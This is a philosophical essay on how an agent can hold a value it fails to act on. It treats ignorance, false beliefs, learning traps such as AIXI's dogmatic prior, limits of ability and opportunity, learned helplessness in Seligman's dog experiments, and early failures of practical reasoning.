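Holistic theories combine these marks. An agent desires something if it has enough of the usual tendencies, such as acting for the thing, enjoying it, thinking it good and noticing news of it. How many are enough is vague. Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring has the same structure, although she doesn't offer it as a theory of desire. On her account, to care about someone is to be motivated to act for that person's good for its own sake, to be glad or sorry at how the person is likely to fare, to notice what affects the person's good, and to feel fear when that good is in danger and relief when the danger passes.

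The view that values are tendencies that can be blocked best explains why the girl who dreads hospitals still cares about her grandmother. On this view, an agent can hold a value without ever acting on it, provided it has enough of the other tendencies, some of which may also be blocked for a time. An agent that had lost all of them for good would still hold a value only on a theory like Schroeder's, and only while it kept learning.

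## Missing knowledge and false beliefs

Ignorance is the easiest impediment to reconcile with holding a value, because it only keeps the agent's tendency to act from being triggered and doesn't block it. It takes several forms, and in some of them the agent doesn't know that anything is missing.

### Five ways of not knowing

An agent may not know which state the world is in. In liar's dice, each player rolls dice and hides them from the others. *Goal-directedness* uses the game as an example because a player can know every combination the dice could show and still not know which one is on the table. The student is in the same position when she doesn't know whether the care home is open to visitors today.

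She may instead not know how to get there. Suppose a volunteer drives a minibus from the station to the home every Saturday, but she has never heard of it. The home is open and her grandmother is in, but she doesn't consider taking the minibus, which would get her there. The post gives a chess example in which a weak program named Shallow Green can't choose to castle, a move that shifts the king and a rook together, because its model of the game leaves castling out.

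Someone can also have all the facts she needs and fail to recognise that a situation bears on her value. When the student's choir asks for volunteers to sing at Elm House on Saturday, she says she is busy. She knows her grandmother lives there, but she doesn't make the connection. Similarly, Shallow Green stores a few endgame positions from which it can win, but it treats its two knights as different pieces, so it may not recognise a stored position with the other knight on the board and may go on to lose. People fail in this way partly because their attention is limited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a model by Lavie in which a hard task uses up a person's attention, so that someone sitting an important exam doesn't register the coughs around her. A student deep in revision may likewise miss the words "Elm House".

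An agent may fail to act on a value because it has a false belief about how the world works. The student may know the home's visiting hours and which bus to take, but stay away because she thinks people with failing memories get nothing from visitors and expects the afternoon to pass as it would between strangers. Players of liar's dice often make this kind of mistake when they assume that a rare roll is less likely just after one has come up.

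Finally, an agent may not know its own values. *Knowing what you want is a prerequisite to getting what you want*, a forum post about motivation, argues that this explains many failures to pursue a goal. Its author chose to study psychology at the start of college, found the classes tedious, and added philosophy two and a half years later with a better idea of what mattered. The author also spent much of a relationship trying to improve a girlfriend, and learned from the break-up to value love more than before. The author admits having no scientific evidence for the post's claims, and the break-up may have created a new value instead of revealing an old one. The post's definition of values as permanent rules this out, but a learner can acquire values, so both explanations remain possible in each case.

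In the first section's frame, the planner used the agent's actual weights, but an agent that doesn't know its own values has to plan with estimates of those weights. If the student's weight on her grandmother's company is 3 but she thinks it is 0.8, she will stay on the sofa, which is worth 1 to her, and may be surprised by how happy she is when her mother makes her visit.

A student who is unsure of the visiting hours can look them up, but one who has never heard of the minibus, or who is sure that visits are pointless, doesn't know there is anything to find out. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that machine learning usually reduces ignorance to uncertainty over variables that the agent already represents. It draws on a 1993 account by Kerwin, who distinguishes uncertainty from error that people defend as truth, taboo (where norms or incentives make a question unaskable) and denial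 (the active suppression of threatening information). An agent can therefore assign sensible probabilities to everything it represents and still miss something it doesn't represent that would serve its values.

### Berries that an animal cannot tell apart

*Goal-directedness* gives a small example in which an animal avoids the food it likes best. Sweet berries are worth +2 to the animal and poisonous ones −100. An observer can see which plant is which, but the animal can't. The observer's picture contains two kinds of berry with two values. The animal's picture contains one kind, and its value is the average of the two, weighted by how common each plant is. If a proportion *p* of the plants is poisonous, then eating from a plant at random is worth:

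(1 − *p*) × 2 + *p* × (−100) = 2 − 102*p*

Walking past is worth 0, so eating and walking past are worth the same when *p* is 2/102, or 1/51, which is one poisonous plant for every fifty sweet ones. If 1 plant in 100 is poisonous, a random meal is worth 0.98 and the animal should eat. If more than 1 plant in 51 is poisonous, it should leave all the berries alone and eat something else.

Suppose that 1 plant in 10 is poisonous. A random meal is then worth −8.2 on average, so the animal walks past every plant. If it learns that the leaves of poisonous plants smell bitter, it can sniff each plant, eat from the nine in ten that are sweet, and gain an average of 1.8 per plant. Its behaviour changes even though it still values sweet berries at +2 and poisonous ones at −100. The smell can be an imperfect guide. As long as the animal never rejects a sweet plant, it should start eating once it mistakes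 fewer than 18 per cent of the poisonous plants for sweet ones, because fewer than 1 in 51 of the plants it accepts will then be poisonous.

An animal that didn't care for sweet berries at all would also have walked past every plant, and it would keep doing so after it learned to sniff. The avoidance only puts an upper limit on how much the animal values a sweet berry. With 1 plant in 10 poisonous, an animal that valued a sweet berry at more than about 11 would find the gamble worth taking, so the value for this animal is at most about 11 and could be 2 or zero.

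### The wasp in the sugar-water trap

The animal with the berries lacks knowledge, while the wasp from the first section has a false belief. If we judge only by where the wasp ends up, it seems to want to be in the trap. *Goal-directedness* instead gives it the goal of bringing food back to the nest, with richer food counting for more. To do this, the paper separates the observer's model of the world from the model it attributes to the wasp. A wasp that enters the trap has little or no chance of getting out in the observer's model, but a much higher chance in the wasp's.

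Suppose, for illustration, that a load of sugar water that reaches the nest is worth 10, a load of nectar from a flower is worth 4, and the wasp always gets home from the flower. If the wasp acts as though it had a 90 per cent chance of leaving the trap, the trap has an expected value of 9, so the wasp flies into it. If the true chance is 2 per cent, the expected value is only 0.2, and the same wasp with the same goal but an accurate belief would go to the flower.

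A definition of intention from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this reading. In its simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. A flower guaranteed to provide a rich load of sugar for the nest would be at least as good for the wasp as the trap, but a flower guaranteed to drown it would not. So the wasp intends to get the sugar but doesn't intend to drown. The definition uses the agent's own beliefs about what causes what, so what actually happens to the wasp doesn't determine what it intended.

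The wasp may have no beliefs about the trap and may simply fly towards the smell of sugar, but a biological account of such errors is similar to one based on false beliefs. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains that animals rely on cues that used to lead to good outcomes, and that people have changed the world faster than the animals' responses can adapt. Gannets, for example, learn to follow fishing boats for an easy meal of discarded fish, which is poor food for their chicks. Even without calling it a belief, we can say that the wasp responds to the smell of sugar as if it could carry the sugar away, as it usually has been able to.

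The review also explains why the mistake can last. Some traps kill an animal the first time it makes the error. Other animals survive but never see the result. A frog, for example, may lay her eggs in a pond that now dries out too early, and leave before it does.

Using false beliefs to explain why an agent doesn't act on a goal is risky, because a strange enough set of false beliefs will fit any goal to any behaviour. *Goal-directedness* therefore counts the complexity of the beliefs against an explanation. The wasp's mistake adds little complexity, since it is a single error about how easily a wasp can get out.

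### Options a learner never tries again

A learner's own earlier choices also limit what it knows. It can't know from experience that an option would serve its values until it tries it, and it usually learns nothing about the options it passes over. Every choice therefore involves a trade-off between exploration (trying things to find out what they are like) and exploitation (taking whatever looks best so far).

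Suppose the student can enjoy her grandmother's company by either visiting or calling. Visits go well 8 times in 10, but calls go well only 4 times in 10 because her grandmother is hard of hearing. The student doesn't know either figure. She tries each once, scoring 1 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't, and from then on always picks the one with the higher average so far.

| First visit | First call | Chance | What she does afterwards |
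|---|---|---|---|
| good | bad | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | visits from then on |
| good | good | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | depends on later results |
| bad | bad | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | depends on later results |
| bad | good | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | telephones from then on |

If her first visit goes badly, perhaps because her grandmother has a cold, and her first call goes well, visits have an average of 0 and calls an average of 1. Later bad calls will lower the average for calls, but the one good call keeps it above 0. She therefore never visits again, and the average for visits stays at 0. So in at least 8 cases out of 100, a student who loves her grandmother's company will permanently settle on calls, even though they work half as often as visits.

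More early experience makes this accident rarer. If she began with three visits and three calls, it would require all three visits to go badly and at least one call to go well, and the chance of that is only about 6 in 1,000. But learners can also get stuck in more complex ways. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, studied a line of customers who choose between two products after seeing how every earlier customer fared. Mathematically, the line behaves like one learner who only exploits. They proved that almost everyone may end up with the worse product, and that more initial data reduces the chance of this much more slowly than the simple case suggests. Pessimism about uncertain options doesn't help, but even a small fraction of optimists improves the result a great deal. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration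 Episodes*, then let each customer make several choices in a row, so that exploring could benefit the customer who did it. The group still typically had some chance of settling on the worse option.

Even an agent that plans ahead perfectly can fail to act on what it values. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable world, updates its beliefs on the evidence, and chooses whatever gives it the highest expected reward over time. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) gave AIXI a starting belief called the dogmatic prior. Under this prior, AIXI suspects that departing from a certain routine will send it to "hell", where its reward is 0 forever. As long as it keeps to the routine, a world with a hell looks exactly like a world without one, so no evidence can change how likely it thinks each one is.

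In their proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI gives its suspicion a probability of 1/(1 + *ε*), where *ε* is any small positive number. If *ε* is 0.1, AIXI is about 91 per cent sure of hell. The expected reward for departing from the routine is then at most about 0.09, which is the chance that there is no hell multiplied by the maximum reward of 1. So AIXI will keep to any routine that it expects to yield more than 0.1, even if another course would yield close to 1. AIXI was meant to be a gold standard, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites this result as a reason why it may never act optimally. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration or some optimism can ease the problem. McLennan and a co-author (2012) reach a related conclusion that, under certain conditions, the best policy for a decision maker who values experiments may lead her to settle on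 an action that teaches her nothing.

People get stuck in similar ways. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a "learning trap" as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, created such a trap with wooden blocks. Each block had spots or stripes, in black or white. Participants decided whether to place each block on a machine, which gave a reward for some blocks and a penalty for others. If they passed over a block, they avoided any penalty but didn't find out what the block would have done. In one version, only the white striped blocks brought a penalty. Someone penalized for a white striped block could easily conclude that all striped blocks were bad, avoid the black striped ones too, and never discover that those brought rewards.

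Adults tended to fall into the trap, while children between four and seven explored more and learned the true rule better. Both groups predicted that a block resembling one that had brought a loss would also bring a loss, but the children were more willing to try it anyway. When Liquin and Gopnik gave adults the kind of evidence that children collect, and children the kind that adults collect, each group learned like the other. This suggests that the adults had learned less because they had seen too little, not because they reasoned badly. An observer who watched an adult repeatedly pass over black striped blocks might have thought that the adult didn't want the reward they gave.

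Learners are also more likely to get stuck avoiding something good than pursuing something bad. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one who underrates an option stops choosing it and doesn't. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and suggested that it could explain behaviour that others attribute to a dislike of risk. For example, a person who wants to travel may never fly because she had one terrible flight, and others may conclude that she values safety more than travel.

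### Ignorance that an agent could cheaply end

The children in the block experiment accepted losses to learn more, while the adults mostly did not. It is harder to tell why an agent fails to act on a value when it could find out what it needs to know with almost no effort and still doesn't. The student, for example, could look at the care home's website in a minute. If she never does, it is unclear whether she lacks the knowledge or the value.

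The argument that she lacks the value depends on how much the information would be worth to her. In the first section, a visit was worth 3 to her and an afternoon on the sofa 1, and she thought she had a one in five chance of getting in. If she looked at the website first, she would visit when the home was open and rest when it wasn't, which is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 on average. Resting without looking is worth 1, so looking gains her 0.4. If the minute it takes is worth 0.05 to her, someone with her values should look. A student who knows all this and doesn't look is not behaving like someone who gives her grandmother's company a weight of 3.

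The same calculation shows the limits of the argument. For a student whose weight on company is *w*, looking gains 0.2 × (*w* − 1), which exceeds 0.05 only if *w* is above 1.25. So her not looking suggests that *w* is at most 1.25, not that it is 0. If one look told her what she needed to know for ten Saturdays, that limit would fall to 1.025. It can never fall below 1, the value of an afternoon's rest, because information about an option she would turn down anyway is useless to her. Not looking therefore shows at most that the value is too weak to make her give up an afternoon's rest. It doesn't show even that if she is a procrastinator, because she might put off looking as readily as visiting.

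The case for saying that she lacks knowledge is that the argument depends on her already knowing that the answer is a minute away and thinking that it might be yes. If she gave herself only a 1 in 100 chance of finding the home open, looking would gain her 0.02, too little to make looking worthwhile, even with a weight of 3. People in learning traps are in this position, because they could easily check but are too confident to see any point in it.

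Some people see the point of finding out but still prefer not to know. Psychologists study them with the "moral wiggle room" task, designed by Jason Dana. As Big Think describes it, one participant chooses between a payout of $5 and one of $6. The choice also affects a second participant, but the chooser doesn't see how unless he asks. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis led by Linh Vu, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. Forty per cent avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

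That drop is hard to explain if the people who avoid the information care only about the money. They would take the $6 whether or not they knew, so they would have no reason to prefer ignorance. The meta-analysis finds evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. Vu suggests that moralising makes this worse because it threatens people's self-image. But people who want an excuse may care a little about the other participant, or only about seeing themselves as generous, and either would make them behave better once they knew. The experiments therefore show that these people care about something besides money, but don't establish that they care about the other participant's welfare.

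It seems best to say that an agent lacks knowledge when it doesn't realise that it could easily find out something useful. If it does realise this and still doesn't look, it has chosen to stay ignorant, and the explanation lies in its weights or its planner. But any measure of how hard it is to find out has to include how hard the answer would be to hear. Suppose a student won't ring her grandmother's care home because she is afraid of what the nurse will tell her about a scan. She is in denial, in Kerwin's sense, and her fear is good evidence that she cares.

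## Limited ability and blocking circumstances

Suppose the student knows the visiting hours, the way to the care home and how much she would enjoy the afternoon. She may still be unable to go, either because she lacks an ability she needs or because circumstances prevent her.

### Ability and opportunity

*On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" may mean that a man has the ability to do something, that he has the chance, or that he has both and can act here and now. A British citizen who could never fill in the form correctly can still apply for a British passport, in the sense that he has the chance but not the ability. The philosopher Alfred Mele had the ability but lacked the chance when he wrote in his office that he was able to golf, but not just then, because the room was too small for a golf course.

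The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes what Mele had in his office as a general ability. An agent has a specific ability when nothing prevents it from acting, as when a trained tennis player stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. An opportunity consists of the outside circumstances that let an agent use an ability it has. The student has a general ability to drive to the care home once she has passed her test, but she has the specific ability only when she also has a car and an open road. The set *A* from the first section contains only what she can do here and now, so being unable to drive and finding the road closed had the same effect on it.

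Some general abilities cover a wider range of circumstances than others. Kittle imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, and Margot, who can do it to any music. Both have a general ability even when no music is playing, but Margot's covers far more situations. This matters when people infer what an agent can do in one situation from what the agent does in another. If the student can drive only in daylight on quiet roads, and the care home is off a motorway, her aunt would be wrong to infer from the student's daily drive to college that she could drive to the care home.

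In a weak sense, people are also able to do whatever they do. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, but had no control over the result. Mele contrasts this simple ability with an intentional ability, which requires some control. A student who falls asleep on the wrong bus and wakes up outside the care home had only the simple ability to get there. An agent can't plan to use such an ability, so we learn nothing about the student's values from the Saturdays when she didn't get there that way.

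The first section left open whether being unable to drive is a gap in knowledge or in available actions. Philosophers disagree about this too. Gilbert Ryle took knowing how to do something to be the ability to do it, while Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that it is knowing, of some way to do it, that it is a way to do it. One of their cases, in the encyclopedia's version, is a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but can still teach others how. If he still knows how to ski, then a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. The student at sixteen seems to have had a different gap, because she could have recited what each pedal does but had never practised. Many philosophers think that a skill requires practice, so it is better to put her inability to drive under *A* than under *b*.

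### Inner and outer obstacles

Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes between narrow and wide abilities. A narrow ability depends only on an agent's inner make-up, so two agents who are exactly alike inside and live under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. A wide ability also depends on the agent's surroundings.

It is sometimes hard to say whether limited ability or circumstances keep someone from acting on a value. Kittle quotes a conversation in which a doctor named Zaner is shocked to hear that one of his patients can write. Her hands are crippled and almost useless, but her husband explains that they have bought a computer with a keyboard so sensitive that she can work it by touching the keys with a "wand". Before they bought it, one could have said with equal accuracy that her hands prevented her from writing or that the lack of a suitable keyboard did. The choice between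 these descriptions makes no difference to how much she wanted to communicate.

The distinction between limited ability and blocking circumstances matters for prediction, because an agent who lacks an ability also lacks it in other situations. If the student can't drive, reopening the road won't get her to her grandmother's care home, and she will also fail to visit a friend in another village off the bus routes. If she can drive but the road is closed, she will probably visit her friend this week and her grandmother when the road reopens.

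The difference between limited ability and blocking circumstances matters less directly for blame. Kittle notes that many of the philosophers who think free will requires the ability to do otherwise mean an ability together with the opportunity to use it. Susan Wolf's version requires that the agent have the necessary skills and that nothing interfere with her use of them. By this standard, the student has an excuse for missing Saturday's visit whether she can't drive or a landslide blocks the road. Nobody can blame her for the landslide, but if her mother has been offering for three years to pay for driving lessons, she can be blamed for refusing them, since she could have taken them.

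For the question of whether she values her grandmother's company, it matters much less which side of the line the obstacle is on. What matters more is whether the obstacle comes before or after the attempt. The traditional theory of ability, known as the conditional analysis, brings this out:

*An agent has the ability to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried.*

Critics object that some people would succeed if they tried but have so strong an aversion that they can't try. One example is the girl with a lifelong dread of hospitals. She would get through the door of the care home if she tried, so on the analysis she is able to go in, though it seems wrong to say that she can. Handfield and Bird's doubts about permanent inner interference apply here because her dread prevents her from even trying to act on her value. An inability to drive, however long it lasts, doesn't raise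 the same doubts about whether someone holds a value, because it prevents only the attempt's success.

### Trying as evidence

Anscombe's remark that the primitive sign of wanting "is trying to get" describes a sign of desire and fails as a definition of it. The remark comes from *Intention*, which Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads as primarily an account of doing something on purpose. Such an account naturally focuses on wants that have already led to action.

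The remark fits agents less well when something has stopped them from acting. In a passage quoted in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Anscombe observes that a man can form an intention and do nothing to carry it out because something prevents him. She wanted to resist the conclusion, which such cases suggest, that we can find out what people intend only by looking into their minds. One way to resist it, at least for values, is to look for attempts as well as results.

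Suppose a landslide blocks the road to the care home. One student drives ten miles, meets the barrier and turns back. Another hears about the landslide on the radio and stays at home. Neither visits, but the first student has shown that she wanted to and where the obstacle lies. The second student may care just as much, but she already knew that she couldn't get through.

How much an attempt reveals depends on the agent's own estimate of its chances. Suppose setting out costs the student an afternoon's rest, worth 1 to her. If her weight on her grandmother's company is *w* and she gives herself a chance *p* of getting through, setting out is worth *p* × *w*. A student who chooses soundly between the two will therefore set out only if:

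*p* × *w* > 1, or equivalently *w* > 1/*p*

If she stays at home thinking she has an even chance, her weight is at most 2. If she thinks she has one chance in ten, it is at most 10, and if she thinks she has one in a hundred, it is at most 100. If she thinks she has no chance, staying at home is compatible with any weight. If she instead sets out thinking she has one chance in ten, her weight is at least 10, provided that she doesn't enjoy the drive for its own sake and isn't going in order to impress her mother.

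An agent's decision to try depends on how likely she thinks she is to succeed. A student will set out if she wrongly thinks the road is open, leaving evidence of her value, but not if she wrongly thinks it is closed. People sometimes attempt what they know is hopeless, perhaps from grief or to show others that they care, but an agent with no such reason has nothing to gain by trying.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the action-based theory may answer that desires that no action could satisfy, such as a desire never to have been born, are only wishes. The student's desire to get past a landslide that nobody will ever clear is more than a wish, because she would take a path over the hill if one opened, whereas no change in the world would give anybody a way never to have been born.

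### Locke's locked room

An agent that does nothing may also be doing what it wants. The philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, first published in 1689, defined liberty as a power to act or not to act as one's mind prefers. To separate liberty from willingness, he imagined that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes and is glad to stay. Locke concludes that the man stays voluntarily but isn't free, because he could not have left.

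An observer who knows about the lock can't tell whether the man likes the company from the fact that he stays. He would still be in the room after an hour if he detested it. If she began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, she should still think so when the hour is up. Likewise, the student's absence from the care home on the day of the landslide doesn't show that she doesn't care, and it doesn't support a claim that she would otherwise have gone.

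However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* emphasises that the man doesn't know the door is locked. If he wanted to leave, he would probably try the handle. Suppose nine in ten people who wanted to leave would try it within an hour, and nobody who was content would. If he doesn't touch the handle for an hour, the odds that he is content rise from even to ten to one. So although the observer can't learn anything from his staying in the room, she can learn a good deal from his not trying to leave. If someone had told him about the lock when he woke, his not trying would be much weaker evidence.

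If he knew about the lock, it would also be harder to say that he chooses to stay. The encyclopedia's notes discuss a worry that choosing not to do something one believes impossible is as problematic as choosing to do it. For example, nobody can decide not to jump over a house. A man who knows he is locked in may therefore be unable to choose to stay, but he can still be glad that he is staying, and his gladness is evidence of what he cares about.

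### Agents that cannot succeed

Locke's man gets what he wants, but other agents may not. *Unsuccessful agents*, a page on Dovetail's agent foundations wiki, describes four ways an agent's environment could prevent it from achieving its values.

The agent may be cut off from all input and output. It then receives no evidence about the world and produces no behaviour to observe.

An agent may observe a great deal and have many actions available, but be unable to detect what matters to its values. A householder who wants to keep radon out of his home is in this position if he has no detector, since radon has no colour or smell. He can open and close windows all day without learning whether it helps. An observer would see plenty of activity but no connection between it and the radon level.

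An agent may also be unable to represent its environment well enough to act in it. Suppose the care home admits visitors every eighth day, and the student can track visiting days only by day of the week. However long she keeps records, she will find that each day of the week is open one time in eight. A Saturday trip is worth 0.375 to her, so she rests instead. If she could represent an eight-day cycle, she would know which Saturdays to go. A limit on how much an agent can compute may have a similar effect, though that is a failure of reasoning, not of the environment.

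Finally, the agent may face an adversary that works out what it wants and acts to prevent it. Suppose the student's brother takes their grandmother out for the day whenever he sees that his sister means to visit. The harder she tries, the less she sees of her grandmother. Someone who looked only at the results might conclude that she was choosing days when her grandmother was out. Once she understood what her brother was doing, her best plan might be to act as though she didn't care, and her behaviour would then be evidence that she lacked a value she actually holds.

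*Unsuccessful agents* treats these four as real agents because it defines agency by how a thing is built. Much of the related literature defines agents purely by their behaviour, and to some researchers who do so, an "unsuccessful agent" sounds like a contradiction. The wiki's argument against them is a thought experiment in which a working program that chooses whatever action it calculates to be best for its goals is moved into one of these environments. Only its surroundings have changed, so it should still count as an agent. By the same reasoning, if the move doesn't alter what the program is built to pursue, it holds the same values in the sealed box as it did outside.

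Someone who prefers a behavioural definition can reply that behaviour includes what a thing would do in other environments, so the sealed program is an agent because it would pursue its goals if someone connected it to the world. This reply is sensible, but it gives up the strict behavioural view, since nothing the sealed program actually does supports the claim. It also brings the two sides close together, though they would still disagree about two programs that would do the same thing in every situation, when one calculates its answers and the other looks them up in an enormous table. A structural view can count the calculating program as an agent without counting the other as one.

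The structural view also has a difficulty, because it must specify which structures count as values. In a program written to maximise a utility function, the values may appear on a labelled line of code. Nobody has found an equivalent in a person, so we mostly infer a person's values from what they do and would do. Still, either view can explain how a blocked agent holds a value, as long as we don't judge values only by what the agent achieves.

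### When the block has gone

Agents may not resume acting on their values as soon as a block lifts. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) found that dogs previously given inescapable shocks often failed to escape later shocks, even when they could.

Their first experiment used 24 dogs in three groups of eight. They strapped the dogs in two of the groups into a harness and gave each dog 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the escape group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average at that point in the session, so the two groups received the same amount of shock but differed in their control over it. The third group was never in the harness.

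The experimenters then gave every dog ten trials in a box divided into two compartments by a shoulder-high barrier. Dogs that had been in the harness rested for a day first. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could end the shock by jumping over the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it started. If the dog didn't jump, the trial stopped 60 seconds after the lights dimmed.

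| Earlier experience | Average time to jump | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 27.00 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.93 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not end | 48.22 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

A week later, five of the six yoked dogs that had done badly failed again on all ten further trials. Nothing in the box prevented them from jumping, but they did not try. They had been blocked earlier, in the harness, where they pressed the panels without success and typically stopped after about 30 shocks.

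Seligman and Maier rejected the idea that these dogs had grown used to the shocks, because the escape group had received just as much shock and jumped normally. Someone who saw only the box might not have known this and might have concluded that the dogs didn't mind the shocks. In earlier work, Overmier and Seligman had raised the shock almost to the level at which a dog's muscles seize up, and dogs with the same history still didn't escape. Such dogs also reacted normally to the first few shocks in the box before they became passive.

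Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. In the harness, pressing the panel did not change the chance that a shock would end. The dogs came to expect the same in the box, so they had no incentive to try. On this account, the passive dogs resemble people in a learning trap. Their belief was true in the harness but false in the box, and because they rarely jumped, they rarely encountered evidence against it.

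A second experiment supported the idea that expectations of control carry over from one place to another. Nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before receiving shocks they could not end in the harness. In the harness, they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience did, and they still escaped when they returned to the box. Nine other dogs first received shocks in the box that ended regardless of what they did, and this did not protect them in the same way.

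In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) tried to restore escape behavior in four dogs that had persistently failed to escape shock. They removed the barrier, leaving only a low divider to step over, and called to each dog from the safe side. One dog began to escape reliably after 20 trials. The other three stayed where they were, so the experimenters put leashes on them and dragged them across during the trials. These dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 forced crossings before they moved by themselves. After that, all four escaped or avoided every shock, even with the barrier back at shoulder height.

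The experiment used only four dogs and had no untreated group for comparison, but the most plausible reading is still that the dogs had wanted the shocks to stop all along. Dragging a dog to safety could teach it to cross only if relief from a shock already worked as a reward, and the dragging itself doesn't teach a dog to dislike shocks. Passive dogs also occasionally jumped the barrier without help and then went back to enduring the shocks, so an agent may hold a value, succeed in acting on it once and still not act on it at the next opportunity.

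In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman wrote that their original explanation of helplessness "got it backward". On the revised theory, passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, produced by the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. Animals learn instead that they have control. When they do, the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, quiets those cells.

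*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, most of it from male rats that could end tail shocks by turning a wheel. When experimenters silenced the medial prefrontal cortex during the shocks, the rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual but later escaped as poorly as rats that had had no control. When experimenters activated the same region in rats without control, those rats later escaped well. Protection against later failure to escape therefore depended on activity in that region, not simply on whether the rat could end the shocks.

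The 1967 theory treats helplessness as a false belief that escape is useless. In the 2016 revision, it is closer to an inner mask, a state that suppresses escape whether or not the animal holds that belief. On either theory, the animal may still care about the shock. The theories suggest different remedies, and an observer who accepts the revision might simply wait. In rats the effect lasts two or three days, and dogs that rested for 48 hours between the harness and their first session in the box escaped normally. The dogs that were still passive after a week had first gone through a session in the box in which they did not escape the shocks.

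The revised theory may not be final. Baratta and colleagues report that control did not protect female rats, even though they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revised theory, argues that there isn't yet enough evidence to deny that helplessness is learned. Anil and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Toward Translational Mechanisms of Learned Helplessness*, still describe two possible sources of the passivity: a bias towards keeping still under threat of punishment and a weaker drive to act.

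People show something similar. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed some people to an unpleasant tone they couldn't stop and gave others problems that had no solution. Both experiences made people worse at escaping noise and solving anagrams afterwards. *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* reports a later experiment in which people made passive by uncontrollable events began to avoid unpleasant sounds again once they had control in a new setting. A granddaughter whom the care home turned away every Saturday for a winter might likewise stay at home in the spring, and one successful visit might not be enough to get her visiting regularly again.

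### Signs left to an observer

An agent that can't act on a value directly can sometimes try to deal with the obstacle. If the student can't drive, she may book lessons. If the road is closed, she may ring the council every week to ask when it will reopen, or look for someone who knows a track over the hill. These are attempts too, so the earlier calculation applies to them. For example, if she thinks the council ignores telephone calls, she has little reason to ring.

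Many such steps would serve other values equally well. Someone who can drive to a care home can also drive to the beach, so driving lessons alone are weak evidence that she values seeing her grandmother. The evidence is stronger if she booked the first lesson in the week her grandmother moved. It is stronger still if she asks about the road to the care home, especially if that road leads nowhere else she would want to go.

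What an agent does once the obstacle is gone is usually the clearest sign of whether it held the value. If the student visits on the first Saturday after the road reopens, when she could have rested or gone to the beach, it is reasonable to think she cared while it was closed. Similarly, Zaner's patient wrote notes once she had a keyboard she could use. Failing to act is weaker evidence that the agent did not hold the value, because the agent may not know the obstacle is gone, or may be in the same state as the dogs in the box.

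Some of the wiki's unsuccessful agents could not show what they value even by seeking an ability, working on the obstacle or taking a chance. The householder can buy a radon detector only if he realises that there is something he can't sense. The student whose brother works against her has a reason to hide every sign of what she values, since he is watching for them. An agent that has always been cut off from the world can't do any of the three, and an observer could learn what it values only by connecting it to something or by examining how it is built.

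## Failures of rationality

On another Saturday, the student knows the visiting hours, has a car, the road is open, and she has nothing more important to do. If she still doesn't visit her grandmother, the fault lies in the planner *P*, which turns her values and beliefs into a choice. Planning has several steps, and it can fail at any of them.

| What goes wrong | What happens on Saturday |
|---|---|
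| She is unclear about her end | She has felt uneasy all week and never connects the feeling with her grandmother |
| She reaches no conclusion about means | She wants to see her grandmother, dislikes the only plan she can think of, and leaves it there |
| She miscalculates | She adds up the journey wrongly and concludes that she would arrive too late |
| Her judgement doesn't move her | She concludes that visiting is best and watches television |
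| She doesn't carry out her intention | She decides to get up now and go, and lies there |

In every row, her grandmother's company can still have a weight of 3.

### Before any conclusion

Philosophers and psychologists have mostly studied people who reach a conclusion about what to do and then fail to act on it. *'Early Stage' Instrumental Irrationality* (Kalis and Kaiser, 2018) also describes people who never reach a conclusion. One example is someone who always comes home from work unhappy, finds excuses to stay away and complains about being stuck there for life, but has never worked out whether she wants another job. Others know they want to change a relationship but think only of steps they immediately reject, such as family therapy.

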